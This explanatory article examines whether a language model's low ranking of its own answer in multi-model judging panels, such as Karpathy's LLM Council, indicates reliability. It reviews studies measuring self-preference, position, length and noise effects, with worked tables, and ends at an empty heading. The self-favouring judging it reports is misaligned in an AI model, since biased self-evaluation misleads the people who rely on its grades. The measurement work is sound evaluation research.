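# When a language model ranks its own answer low: sign of reliability or artefact of measurement

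## The observation and the three claims drawn from it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can grade text as well as write it. Developers now use them widely as graders because they are much faster and cheaper than people. In some set-ups, several models answer the same question, and each then ranks all the answers, including its own. The group of models is called a panel, and a model is called a judge when it ranks the answers. A judge's self-rank is the place it gives its own answer, with 1 the best. On a panel of four, a self-rank of 4 means that the judge put its own answer last.

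People who run panels of language models as judges keep noticing that the models rank other models' answers above their own. Some find this reassuring, because we tend to trust a person who admits that a colleague did the job better. Whether a language model's low self-rank justifies similar trust depends on what that rank consists of and which conclusion the user draws from it.

The low ranking is surprising partly because other research has found self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answer beyond what the answer's quality warrants. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that leading models favour their own text over text by other models or by people. The discussion there includes an explanation that doesn't require a model to favour an answer because it is its own. When one model answers a multiple-choice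 question on a matter of opinion and a second model checks the choice, the checker in effect has to answer the question too, and then compare. A copy of the first model will agree with it more often than a different model would, and so will more often mark the answer correct, just as a person answering the same question twice would tend to agree with themselves.

Self-preference is the gap between where a judge ranks its own answer and where that answer belongs. The gap can be negative, and it cannot be determined from the self-rank alone. A judge that ranks its own answer third may be underrating a good answer, ranking a mediocre one fairly or overrating a bad one.

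### Karpathy's LLM Council

The best-known version of the observation comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla. Around 22 November 2025 he posted a small program called LLM Council ("LLM" for large language model) on GitHub, as Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) noted a day later. According to VentureBeat's *A weekend vibe code hack by Andrej Karpathy quietly sketches the missing ...*, he wanted company while reading a book and wrote the program over a weekend, leaving most of the code to AI assistants. *Language Model Council* (2024) had earlier described a similar idea, in which 20 models wrote tests together, answered them and evaluated one another's answers. In the main case study, the answers were open-ended replies to interpersonal conflicts. The researchers used many judges because they considered a single model too partial to grade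 such subjective tasks.

Karpathy's program works in three stages. In the first, it sends the user's question separately to every member of the panel. The default members were OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.

The program then labels the answers Response A, Response B and so on, places them under the original question and asks each model to write down what every response does well and poorly. Each model must end with a numbered list from best to worst. The ranking is blind, so the models do not see the names of the models that wrote the answers. According to *llm council*, a review of the code by the software company VirtusLab, Karpathy said this was to keep the models from favouring anyone.

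Each judge sees its own answer when ranking, because the code builds one prompt from all the answers and sends it to every member. VirtusLab's review agrees, although VentureBeat's description of each model receiving the responses "of its counterparts" could suggest otherwise.

Other features of the code affect how to read the result. The ranking request opens a fresh conversation and doesn't tell the judge that one of the responses is its own. The program keeps the key that links letters to models, and a user can see how a model ranked its own answer only by applying that key afterwards. The procedure therefore doesn't ask a judge to assess itself, though whether it could recognise its own answer from the style is an empirical question. The program assigns the letters without shuffling, and all the judges read the answers in the same order, so if models favour whatever comes first or last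 in a list, the same answer benefits with every judge. The prompt also leaves "best" undefined. Both VentureBeat and VirtusLab describe the judges as ranking for accuracy and insight, but the ranking prompt in the code names neither as a standard. Accuracy appears only in a sample reply that illustrates the format, next to remarks on detail and depth.

In the last stage, a "chairman" model receives the question, the answers and the reviews, this time with the models' names attached, and writes a single final answer. By default the chairman was Gemini 3 Pro, which had also answered the question and reviewed the answers. The program also averages the ranks each answer received, including the rank each model gave its own answer.

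Karpathy, who had been giving the panel chapters of his book, wrote on X that the models were quite often "surprisingly willing to select another LLM's response as superior to their own". VentureBeat reports that the judges consistently praised GPT-5.1 as the most insightful and rated Claude lowest. Karpathy read the same answers and disagreed with the top choice. He found GPT-5.1 too wordy and preferred Gemini's output, which he called "condensed and processed".

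The observation comes from one reader and one book. It includes no counts, so we can't tell how often each model ranked Claude's answer last. If "consistently" covers Claude's own rankings, then Claude ranked its own answer last, which would be the clearest case of the phenomenon.

### Other informal trials

Three months earlier, in August 2025, another experimenter had published a similar experiment. One model wrote a challenging question, several others answered it, and models then judged the answers without knowing which model had written each one. Most did not rate their own answer highest. The experimenter called this "algorithmic humility" and thought it challenged the usual assumptions about bias in AI systems.

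Neither observation, as stated, needs humility to explain it. Suppose four models each write an answer, then rank all four answers and agree completely on the order. The model that wrote the best answer ranks itself first, and the other three rank themselves second, third and fourth. The average self-rank is 2.5, and three of the four models have ranked a rival above themselves, though none is biased against its own answer. Neutral judges on any panel of three or more should therefore produce the result that "most models did not rate their own answers highest". Finding out whether a judge ranks its own answer too low requires comparing its self-rank with the rank that other judges, or some outside standard, give the same answer. Controlled studies make this comparison, but it can't be made from a count of how often models rank themselves first.

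The two trials count against the crude expectation that every model will reliably rank its own work high even when the names are hidden. That conclusion is much weaker than a finding that models underrate themselves.

The form of the request also matters a great deal. Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* asked six models directly how they ranked, without showing them any answers. Four of them (Sonar Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each put themselves first, though at most one could have been right. Three of the four companies on Karpathy's default panel have a model in this group. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 each chose third place and defended it as the better calibrated answer. The poll measured stated self-placement, which is what a model says when asked outright how it compares with others. This differs from a self-rank, because a judge on a blind panel has texts to compare,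 whereas a model in this poll had only what it had learned in training about itself and its competitors, and a trained way of talking about them. Six replies from a single round settle nothing about these models in particular, but they are a reason not to treat "ranks its own answer low" and "speaks modestly about itself" as the same trait.

### Three claims

Users who take a low self-rank as a good sign may be making any of three claims. The first is that the rank warns that this particular answer is poor and the reader should look at another one. The second is that the model is more reliable in general, so its answers deserve more trust than those of a model that always ranks itself first. The third is that the model is a better judge, so its verdicts on other models' answers deserve extra weight. The August experimenter came close to the third claim by going from the self-ranks to asking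 whether models could fairly grade students' work, moderate content and review code.

These claims are about different things, and one example is enough to contrast them. A panel of four models is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 6 or 8. There are 16 multiples of 6 and 12 multiples of 8, but 24, 48, 72 and 96 are multiples of both, so the correct answer is 16 + 12 − 4 = 24. Three models answer 24. The fourth, model D, doesn't subtract the overlap and answers 28. In the ranking stage, D reads all four answers and ranks its own last.

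D is right to rank its own answer last, and a user who took the low self-rank as a warning about the answer would have been well served. D also did well as a judge, since it picked out the one wrong reply even though that reply was its own. But it failed a school arithmetic problem that the other three models got right. The more often D is right to rank itself last, the weaker the case for using it to answer questions.

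In a changed version of the example, D correctly replies 24, one of the others replies 28, and D still ranks itself last. The warning is now a false alarm, because D has placed a wrong reply above a right one. Anyone who trusted D more because of its self-criticism would be doing so because of a ranking error.

Another possibility is that all four reply 24 and D's explanation is the clumsiest. D then belongs in last place even though its answer is correct. A ranking is relative, so some answer must come last even when every answer is excellent. A low self-rank can therefore indicate at most that an answer is worse than the others on the panel; it doesn't measure how good the answer is in absolute terms.

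The conflict is clearer over many questions. Suppose D ranks itself last on 60 of 100 questions. If those rankings are correct, D wrote the panel's worst answer 60 times, compared with about 25 times for each model if all four were equally good. If many of the rankings are wrong, D is a poor judge, at least of its own work. The 60 low ranks therefore can't be evidence that D is both a good source of answers and a good judge.

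For many purposes, a model that is often wrong but flags its errors may be safer to use than one that errs less often but never flags them, so a defender of self-critical models can reasonably argue that reliability means more than accuracy. But this benefit depends entirely on whether the low ranks match the bad answers, not on how many low ranks there are. A model that always ranked itself last would look the most self-critical, but its self-rank would carry no information about any particular answer.

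The claims also call for different evidence. Testing the warning means checking, over many questions with known answers, whether a single model is wrong more often where it ranked itself low. Testing general reliability means comparing models to see whether those with lower self-ranks, after allowing for the quality of their answers, give correct answers more often. Testing judging means measuring how closely a model's ranking of other models' answers matches a trusted standard, with its own answer left out. One claim can be true while another is false. If every model on a panel ranked itself lower whenever it made a mistake, the warning would work perfectly. But the strongest model, which seldom makes mistakes, would mostly rank itself high, and a user who picked the model with the lowest self-ranks would end up with the weakest one.

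Karpathy's book chapters contain a possible case of the same conflict, involving Gemini rather than Claude. If Gemini joined in the consistent praise for GPT-5.1, it ranked a rival above its own answer, which Karpathy, the only human reader, liked best. By his standard that self-rank was too low. VentureBeat suggests that the judges may share a bias towards length, certain kinds of formatting or a confident tone. Other judges also preferred GPT-5.1. AutoBench, a benchmark in which language models rank one another's answers, used 21 ranking models in its fourth run and put Gemini 3 Pro third, behind GPT-5.1, with 4.39 on a scale from 1 to 5, although Gemini does very well on conventional exam-style tests. AutoBench attributes this to weaker models having trouble recognising the subtler merits of stronger models' answers. On either account, a judge could rank its own answer below a rival's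 because it shares a bias or limitation with the rest of the panel, without having found any fault in the answer. Still, Karpathy's preference is one man's taste, and it does not quite contradict the panel, because an answer can be both the most insightful of the four and too wordy.

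## What determines where a model ranks its own answer

Where a judge ranks its own answer depends on how good the answer is compared with the others on the panel, whether the judge tends to prefer its own answers, how it reacts to the order and length of the answers, and chance. A self-rank combines all of these into a single number.

A ranking is relative, so a model's self-rank can fall just because someone added a better model to the panel. Self-preference also moves the answer above or below the rank its quality merits. *UDA* (2025), a paper on correcting biased judges, reports self-preference from −38% to +90% relative to other judges on one set of questions. A judge may also favour the answer listed first or the longest one, and may rank the same answers differently on a second reading.

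We can write this as a formula. Let n be the number of models on the panel and r(k, j) the rank that judge k gives to model j's answer. Then:

r(k, j) = (n + 1)/2 + b(j) + g(k, j) + noise

Here (n + 1)/2 is the middle of the ranking. The term b(j) is how far from the middle the whole panel places model j's answers, and it is negative for good answers because rank 1 is best. The term g(k, j) is how far judge k's placement of model j's answers differs from the panel's. When a model judges its own answers, this term becomes g(j, j), which is negative if the model ranks them better than the panel does.

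*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of split for models that compare answers in pairs. It starts with an extra term for how highly each judge scores answers overall. That term drops out because the judge divides one point between the two answers in each pair, so it can't score both highly. The term also drops out of a ranking, because every judge must use each rank from 1 to n exactly once.

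The b(j) term represents the panel's shared opinion, which may be wrong. If every judge overrates confident answers, the formula counts confidence as quality, and only an outside standard such as human ratings can separate the two.

### What an unbiased panel looks like

Low self-ranks are common even without bias. If a judge put five answers in random order, its own would land in the bottom two 40% of the time. A panel of n judges that agree perfectly also produces the pattern Karpathy noticed. All but one rank another model's answer first, one ranks its own answer last, and the average self-rank is (n + 1)/2.

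Random ranking produces the same average rank of (n + 1)/2 and, on average, the same number of models that put a rival first. So neither figure can distinguish a panel of perfect judges from one that ignores the answers.

The average self-rank of a whole panel shows whether its models overrate themselves on balance, which one model's self-rank can't show. Every judge's ranks add up to the same total, so a judge that moves its own answer up has to move others down. For a panel of n models, the average answer rank bias (outside rank minus self-rank) therefore equals the gap between (n + 1)/2 and the average self-rank, multiplied by n/(n − 1). Anyone who runs Karpathy's four-model council can check this over a few hundred questions. An average self-rank of 2.5 means that the models' overratings and underratings of themselves balance out. An average of 2.0 means that the models placed their own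 answers two-thirds of a place higher, on average, than the other judges did, but it doesn't show which models were responsible.

### Why severity matters for scores and not for ranks

Many panels use scores instead of ranks, and then severity matters: some judges give low scores to everyone. Educational testing has long had this problem with human examiners, and one of its standard tools is a statistical model called many-facet Rasch measurement. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to human and machine ratings of summaries. The model predicts the odds that a judge gives a summary a certain score instead of the score just below it:

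log(odds of the higher score) = quality of the summary − severity of the judge − difficulty of the criterion − difficulty of that step on the scale

When one judge scores two summaries on the same criterion, its severity lowers both scores by the same amount. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the severity and leaves the difference in quality. A harsh judge and a lenient judge can therefore rank the same answers in the same order while giving them very different scores.

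Models can differ greatly in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The strictest and most lenient judges differed in severity by 219 points. Yet all the judges' scores correlated about equally well with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so checking correlation alone would have missed the difference. Changing from one version of a model to another shifted its severity by up to 133 points.

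A model's low score for its own work is hard to interpret. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026), language models scored one another's written reasoning about the risk posed by merchants. With the names hidden, GPT-5.1 scored its own reasoning 0.30 below the consensus of the other judges, and Claude 4.5 scored its own 0.16 below. The paper calls this a self-critical style. But a judge that scored every model 0.30 below the consensus would score itself 0.30 below too, so before calling a judge self-critical we need to know that it was less harsh with the other models.

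Severity leaves a ranking unchanged only if the judge applies it equally to every answer. A judge that is especially strict with answers that cite no sources will rank those answers lower, including its own if they cite none.

### Three measures of self-preference

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) defined three measures in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* and used them on a panel of eight models answering medical questions. Each judge ranked all eight answers and scored them from 0 to 5.

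Answer rank bias compares the ranks that different judges give to the same answer:

answer rank bias = average of r(k, j) over the n − 1 other judges − r(j, j)

A positive value means the model ranks its own answer closer to first than the other judges do. The measure compares how different judges rank the same answer, so it does not depend on how well the model writes. Because it uses ranks, it is also unaffected by how harshly each judge scores.

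Answer score bias makes the same comparison with scores. If s(k, j) is the score judge k gives to model j's answer, then:

answer score bias = s(j, j) − average of s(k, j) over the n − 1 other judges

The subtraction is reversed because high scores are good, so a positive value again means that the model favours its own answer. This measure also holds the answer fixed, but it doesn't correct for severity.

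Own-answer win rate is the share of rival answers that a judge ranks below its own, counted over all questions. For a single question:

own-answer win rate = (n − r(j, j))/(n − 1)

This measure holds the judge fixed and compares different answers, so a model can score high simply by writing better answers. The formula also shows that the win rate contains no more information than the self-rank; for example, a win rate of 50% is equivalent to an average self-rank of (n + 1)/2.

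An invented panel of four shows how far the measures can diverge. Each cell gives the rank a judge gave an answer, with the score in brackets. Each judge's verdict on its own answer is in bold.

| Judge | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **2 (4.0)** | 1 (4.5) | 3 (3.5) | 4 (3.0) |
| B | 1 (3.0) | **2 (2.5)** | 3 (2.0) | 4 (1.5) |
| C | 2 (4.0) | 3 (3.5) | **1 (4.5)** | 4 (3.0) |
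| D | 1 (4.5) | 2 (4.0) | 4 (3.0) | **3 (3.5)** |

Model A, for example, ranks itself 2, while the others rank it 1, 2 and 1. Its outside rank is 4/3, or 1.33, and its answer rank bias is 1.33 − 2 = −0.67. The same steps for all four models give:

| Model | Self-rank | Outside rank | Answer rank bias | Answer score bias | Own-answer win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.33 | −0.67 | +0.17 | 67% |
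| B | 2 | 2.00 | 0.00 | −1.50 | 67% |
| C | 1 | 3.33 | +2.33 | +1.67 | 100% |
| D | 3 | 4.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 | 33% |

D ranks its own answer lower than any other model ranks its own, but it still overrates itself by a full place, because every other judge put D's answer last. A user looking only at self-ranks would wrongly pick D as the modest one. A and B have the same self-rank and the same win rate, but only A underrates itself.

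The score measure wrongly makes B look very hard on itself and A slightly generous to itself, in both cases because B scores severely. B gives every answer 1.5 points less than the other judges give an answer in the same place. Adding 1.5 points to all of B's scores changes B's score bias to 0 and A's to −0.33, which agrees in sign with the ranks.

Awuni and colleagues found the same problem in real data from four families of models. Each judge saw answers from another model in its family, never its own, so the study measured bias towards the judge's family. When they compared how much support a judge gave its own family with how much it gave the others, they found a strong bias for Qwen (0.160), whose answers were the best, and almost none for Yi (−0.004), whose answers were the worst. Across the four families, this measure correlated with answer quality at 0.95. When they instead compared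 how much support different judges gave the same family, Qwen and Yi both scored 0.076.

Psychologists who study how people overrate themselves have long argued about the same choice. Some compare how a person rates themselves with how they rate other people, which gives the wrong result when the person really is better than the others. Others compare the person's self-rating with how other people rate them, which gives the wrong result when the person rates everyone generously. In *Conceptualizing and Assessing Self-Enhancement Bias*, Kwan, John and colleagues (2008) tested a method that removes both problems. They found that when people give rankings, the second comparison is equivalent to that method. Answer rank bias makes the second comparison for language models. Kwan and colleagues also found that rankings have limitations of their own.

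One weakness of answer rank bias is that the outside rank is still only the opinion of other language models. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings instead. They fitted this equation to the scores of nine judges:

judge's score = judge's general level + slope × human score + bonus for its own answers + bonus for its family's answers + adjustment for the criterion + error

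The general level accounts for how severe a judge is, and the slope accounts for how much its scores change with quality compared with people's. For example, a simulated judge with a slope of 0.8 and an own-answer bonus of 0.25 gives 0.4 to another model's answer and 0.65 to its own when people rate both at 0.5. The bonus can also be negative, as it was for one of the nine judges. But human ratings are expensive, since three people had to rate each of 5,364 answers, and the raters didn't always agree.

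Neither method shows why a judge favours its own answers. Suppose a model uses many headings in its answers and, as a judge, ranks answers with many headings higher than the other judges do. It will have a positive answer rank bias, but it would favour any answer with many headings, whoever wrote it.

### Order and length

The order in which judges read the answers often affects which one they pick. Awuni and colleagues showed every pair of answers in both orders, and the judge picked a different winner the second time in 55.4% of cases. A judge choosing at random would do so in half of the cases, so a higher rate means that judges are following the position of the answer. The rate for the judge from the Gemma family was 78.8%.

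Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, found the same problem in models that rank longer lists of recommendations. The order of the options in the scoring instructions can also change which answer ranks first. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared a fixed order with a balanced one, and for the least biased judge the top-ranked answer changed in 21% to 38% of cases.

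If all judges read the answers in the same order and favour the first equally, the first model's self-rank and outside rank rise by the same amount. The effect cancels in answer rank bias but still distorts the self-rank. If one judge favours the first answer more than the others do, and its own answer always comes first, the result looks the same as self-preference. Karpathy's program is open to this problem because it never shuffles the answers. Ansari and colleagues shuffled the answers separately for every judge and question. They then estimated how much each position shifted a rank, and subtracting that amount did not change their pooled result.

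Length also has a strong effect. On the medical questions, Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places better on average, after controlling for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position in the list. Some of this advantage may be deserved, because a longer answer can contain more useful detail.

A model that writes short answers but prefers long ones when judging will often rank its own answers low. If the other judges also prefer long answers, as VentureBeat suspected of Karpathy's panel, they will rank the model's answers low too, and its answer rank bias may be close to zero.

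### The top and bottom of a ranking

If every other judge ranks an answer first, the model that wrote it can only agree with them or underrate itself. Likewise, it can only agree or overrate itself when everyone else ranks its answer last. In general, answer rank bias must lie between the outside rank minus n and the outside rank minus 1, where n is the number of answers ranked.

This makes it misleading to compare the biases of strong and weak models directly. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, the other judges gave Claude Opus 5's answers an average rank of about 2, so its answer rank bias couldn't be much higher than +1. Its bias of +0.97 was nearly the maximum possible, but only the fourth largest of the eight. A model whose answers the others ranked around seventh could have had a bias of +6.

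A model's standing on the panel also limits how far it can underrate itself. The best model can rank its answer far too low, but the worst model has little room to do so because its answer usually belongs near the bottom already. If both make the same number of random ranking mistakes, the best model will therefore tend to look as if it underrates itself, and the worst as if it overrates itself.

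### How noise imitates modesty and vanity

Suppose a judge ranks five answers correctly 70% of the time and randomly the other 30%. A random rank is 3 on average. If the judge's own answer is the best, its average self-rank is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6. If its own answer is the worst, it is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4. A judge with the best answer therefore seems to underrate itself and a judge with the worst answer seems to overrate itself, though neither has any self-preference.

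The same thing happens when judges compare answers in pairs. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split a judge's measured bias into two parts:

bias = (share of questions where its own answer is worse × how often it picks its own answer there) − (share where its own answer is better × how often it rejects its own answer there)

They call these parts unearned credit and unrecognised merit. Under this formula, a judge that chooses by coin toss has a bias of 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.3 if its own answer is better on 80% of the questions, and +0.3 if its own answer is better on only 20%. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's wrong answers with other models' wrong answers to the same questions, to see whether the judge picked those just as often. In their experiments, this kind of uncertainty explained most of the apparent self-preference.

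In a well-known human parallel, often called the Dunning–Kruger effect, people who do badly on a test tend to overestimate how they did compared with others, while people who do well slightly underestimate it. *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002) argued that this pattern follows from statistical regression combined with most people's belief that they are better than average, in contrast to a popular explanation that unskilled people can't see their own mistakes. The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* describes one cause as "double dipping", in which researchers use the same test score to sort people by ability and to calculate how wrong their estimates were.

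Karpathy's program includes the self-rank in the average rank it reports for each answer, which can lead to a milder form of double dipping. Comparing a self-rank with that average understates the gap by a quarter on a panel of four. The outside rank avoids this by leaving the self-rank out.

Using the outside rank also removes the effect of noise, but only if all the judges are equally noisy. If the other judges also rank at random 30% of the time, they will place the best answer at 1.6 on average, and the answer rank bias will be zero. But suppose the best model is a perfect judge and the others are noisy. It places its own answer at 1, the others place it at 1.6 on average, and the bias is +0.6. Or suppose the worst model is noisy and the others are perfect. It places its own answer at 4.4 on average, the others place it at 5, and the bias is again +0.6. So if the models that write the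 best answers are also the most accurate judges, a panel can have a positive average bias without any self-preference.

Noise can't explain every positive result, because it has hardly any effect on answers that belong in the middle. In the study by Ansari and colleagues, the other judges placed GPT-5.6 Sol's answers close to the middle of the eight, and Sol still ranked them almost three places higher than they did.

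The noise in real judges' verdicts depends heavily on the task and the model. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had three models judge the same answers three times on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. The most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. But in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models gave identical scores across three runs 92.3% and 97.3% of the time. The more consistent of the two agreed less with human ratings, so a judge can repeat the same errors across runs.

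Ranking probably increases noise when answers are close in quality, because a judge that sees no difference must still put one answer above the other. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which repeated each judgement 50 times, found that forcing a choice between two answers makes differences appear where none exist. Ansari and colleagues ran each judging condition only once, so they couldn't measure noise directly, but they did have the judges rank some of the answers again without the scoring criteria. The two rankings agreed on 91.5% of pairs, but the full order of eight answers was identical only 16.1% of the time. A mid-ranked model whose answer is close in quality to the others can therefore move a place or two for reasons unrelated to quality.

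Repeating a ranking and averaging the results doesn't solve the problem, because 1.6 is already the average. Taking the most common rank works better. The judge that ranks at random 30% of the time still puts an answer that belongs first in first place in 76% of its rankings, because a random ranking also puts it there one time in five. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that majority votes over repeated judgements improve up to about 20 repetitions and only a little after that.

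## What controlled studies find about self-ranks

Researchers noticed self-preference soon after they began using language models as judges. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers thought they had too little data to call any of this bias. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models favoured their own news summaries. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found the same tendency in GPT-4, and that judges rated text more highly than people did when the judge could easily predict its wording. These models are now several generations old, and the experiments mostly compared answers two at a time, so they reveal little about where a model ranks itself among many.

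### Eight models and 620 clinical questions

The medical panel run by Ansari and colleagues provides the fullest evidence on ranks. It used 620 questions across 30 specialties that practising American physicians had submitted to the online platform OpenEvidence. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question in the role of the relevant specialist. Each model then judged all eight answers to every question, which produced 4,960 rankings.

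The answers carried no model names, and the prompt instructed the judges not to guess which model wrote each one. The judges scored each answer on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness. They then used their overall clinical judgement to rank the eight answers from best to worst, without ties. The ranking didn't have to follow the scores.

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other seven judges ranked the same answers. The average gap was 1.22 places, with a margin of error of 0.04. That is about 17% of the largest possible gap, which is seven places in a list of eight.

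Rearranging the formula for the own-answer win rate gives the average self-rank on a panel of eight:

self-rank = 1 + 7 × (1 − own-answer win rate)

Qwen 3.5 122B, for example, ranked its own answer above 30.2% of its rivals' answers, so its average self-rank was 1 + 7 × 0.698 = 5.89. Adding its answer rank bias of 0.73 gives its outside rank, 6.62. The table below shows the same calculation for all eight models, ordered from best to worst by the other judges' rankings.

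| Model | Own-answer win rate | Self-rank | Outside rank | Answer rank bias | Answer score bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.04 | 2.01 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.44 | 3.66 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 2.84 | 4.08 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.81 | 4.46 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.74 | 4.68 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
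| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.02 | 4.70 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.89 | 6.62 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.68 | 7.00 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

The average self-rank is 3.43, whereas a panel with no net bias would average 4.5. Multiplying the 1.07 difference by 8/7 gives 1.22, which matches the published bias.

Only the two Qwen models placed themselves in the lower half of the ranking, and the other judges placed them lower still. These models wrote the weakest answers and still ranked them slightly too high, so their low self-ranks are not evidence of modesty. The table shows no case of a model ranking its own good answer near the bottom.

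Very low self-ranks were also rare among the strongest models. Over 620 questions, Claude Opus 5 compared its own answers with 4,340 rival answers, seven per question, and ranked about 26 of them higher. To rank itself last on a question, it had to rank all seven rivals higher, so it could have done this on at most four questions. GPT-5.6 Terra could have done it on at most 39.

Karpathy's observation would still have held on this panel. Opus came first in 69.3% of all 4,960 rankings. Even if it put itself first every time, the other seven judges must have put it first in about 65% of their rankings. So a user watching this panel would have seen models rank Opus's answer above their own on most questions, even though every model overrated its own answers on average. Both can be true because a judge can overrate its own answer by ranking it third instead of fifth, while still ranking another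 model's answer first.

Ansari and colleagues had not finished their blinded physician review, so they could not check whether a judge that disagreed with the panel about its own answer was sometimes right. GPT-5.6 Sol's rankings may have reflected clinical merit in its own answers that the other seven judges' rankings did not. That can't fully explain the bias of all eight models, though, because their answers compete for the same eight places and can't all deserve to move up. Each model also wrote only one answer to each question, so its bias might differ with a new set of answers.

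### Harsh scores and high ranks

GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers low but ranked them high. Its answer score bias was −0.75 on a scale from 0 to 5, by far the lowest on the panel. It gave its own answers about 3.7 on average, while the other judges gave them about 4.4. It ranked those answers above 93.7% of its rivals' answers, and only GPT-5.6 Sol had a larger answer rank bias. The most likely explanation is that Terra scores harshly and gave the other answers even lower scores.

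By contrast, Qwen 3.5 122B scored its own answers 0.64 points higher than the other judges did, one of the largest upward gaps on the panel, but still ranked them near the bottom. Its answers were so far behind that the higher scores barely changed their rank.

*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* calls GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 self-critical. Terra's score bias was more than twice as negative as either of theirs. A ranking might have shown that those two models favoured themselves, but this comparison doesn't prove it, because the scales and tasks differ.

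### Changing the criteria, the subject and the format

Judges might favour their own answers because they write them to meet the same standards they are asked to apply. Ansari and colleagues tested this by removing the five criteria and asking the judges to rank answers to 100 of the questions on overall quality alone. The average bias was +1.26, almost the same as before. Seven of the eight judges still clearly favoured their own answers. The exception was Qwen 3.8 27B, whose bias of +0.16 was too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. The judges picked the same best answer with and without the criteria 87.1% of the time. Naming the models that wrote the answers also made little difference.

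The bias depended little on medical specialty. Its average ranged from +0.91 in radiology to +1.54 in family medicine, and the differences between specialties were no larger than chance would produce. The differences between judges were more than four times as large.

Judges also favoured answers from their own model family. A family's two judges ranked the family's two answers, on average, 1.27 places better than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it can't by itself show that judges favour the other model in their family.

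Combining the family average with the main result gives a rough answer. Let s be the number of places by which a judge favours its own answer, compared with how judges from other families rank it, and let f be the same number for its sibling's answer. Then:

(s + f)/2 = 1.27

s − f/7 = 1.22

The second equation contains f because the sibling is one of the seven outside judges in answer rank bias. Solving the two equations gives s of about 1.4 and f of about 1.2. If both published averages weight the eight models equally, judges favoured a sibling's answers almost as much as their own. That would fit a preference for the family's way of writing or reasoning better than a preference for a model's own text. A panel with two models from the same family also slightly understates self-preference, because the sibling raises the outside rank.

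In a second experiment, Ansari and colleagues used consultations instead of single answers. They took 200 teaching cases in which an actor would normally play the patient. Each of the eight models acted as the physician in every case, and a ninth model, Mistral Small 3.1, played the patient. Each consultation ran to eight turns, four from each side. The judges ranked the eight consultations for each case after seeing the first two, four, six or all eight turns.

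| Turns shown | Average answer rank bias | Self-rank of Qwen 3.5 122B | Self-rank of Gemini 3.1 Pro | Self-rank of Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.57 | 2.92 | 3.59 | 4.39 |
| 4 | +0.53 | 4.23 | 4.47 | 3.74 |
| 6 | +0.62 | 4.93 | 4.77 | 2.90 |
| 8 | +0.61 | 5.91 | 5.00 | 1.81 |

The average bias was about half as large as for single answers and showed no clear trend with length. It was positive for all 32 combinations of model and length, but three results were not statistically significant: both Claude models at two turns and Qwen 3.8 27B at eight. GPT-5.6 Sol's bias averaged +0.89, compared with +2.94 for single answers. The size of a model's bias on one task is therefore a poor guide to its size on another.

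The self-ranks moved much more than the biases did. Qwen 3.5 122B had the best medical consultations on the panel after two turns and the worst after eight, and its self-rank fell from 2.92 to 5.91. Its answer rank bias stayed positive throughout, between +0.38 and +0.62. Its self-rank fell because its consultations got worse relative to the other models', though a user who saw only the self-ranks might think the model had become humbler. Opus's self-rank improved because its consultations got better relative to the others'.

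Gemini 3.1 Pro also placed itself in the lower half after six and eight turns. The other judges ranked it about two-thirds of a place lower, at 5.4 and 5.7. Low self-ranks therefore occurred outside the Qwen family too, but again for answers that the other judges considered weak.

The two Claude models came closest in the study to being self-critical judges, but only in their scores. Both scored their own consultations lower than the other judges did at every length, with gaps of −0.53 for Opus and −0.48 for Sonnet after two turns. In the rankings, both models' biases were close to zero after two turns and clearly positive in longer consultations.

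Answer length doesn't explain the bias. Longer consultations ranked much better, as longer single answers did. A consultation twice as long ranked 1.66 places better at two turns and 2.70 to 3.00 places better at the other turn counts. But when a judge's own answer was twice as long as usual, its self-preference was about 0.54 places lower for single answers and 0.24 to 0.33 places higher for consultations. Self-preference may have fallen for single answers because a long answer that every judge ranks near the top leaves its own model little room to rank it higher. But the same limit applies to long consultations, where self-preference grew.

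### Panels outside medicine

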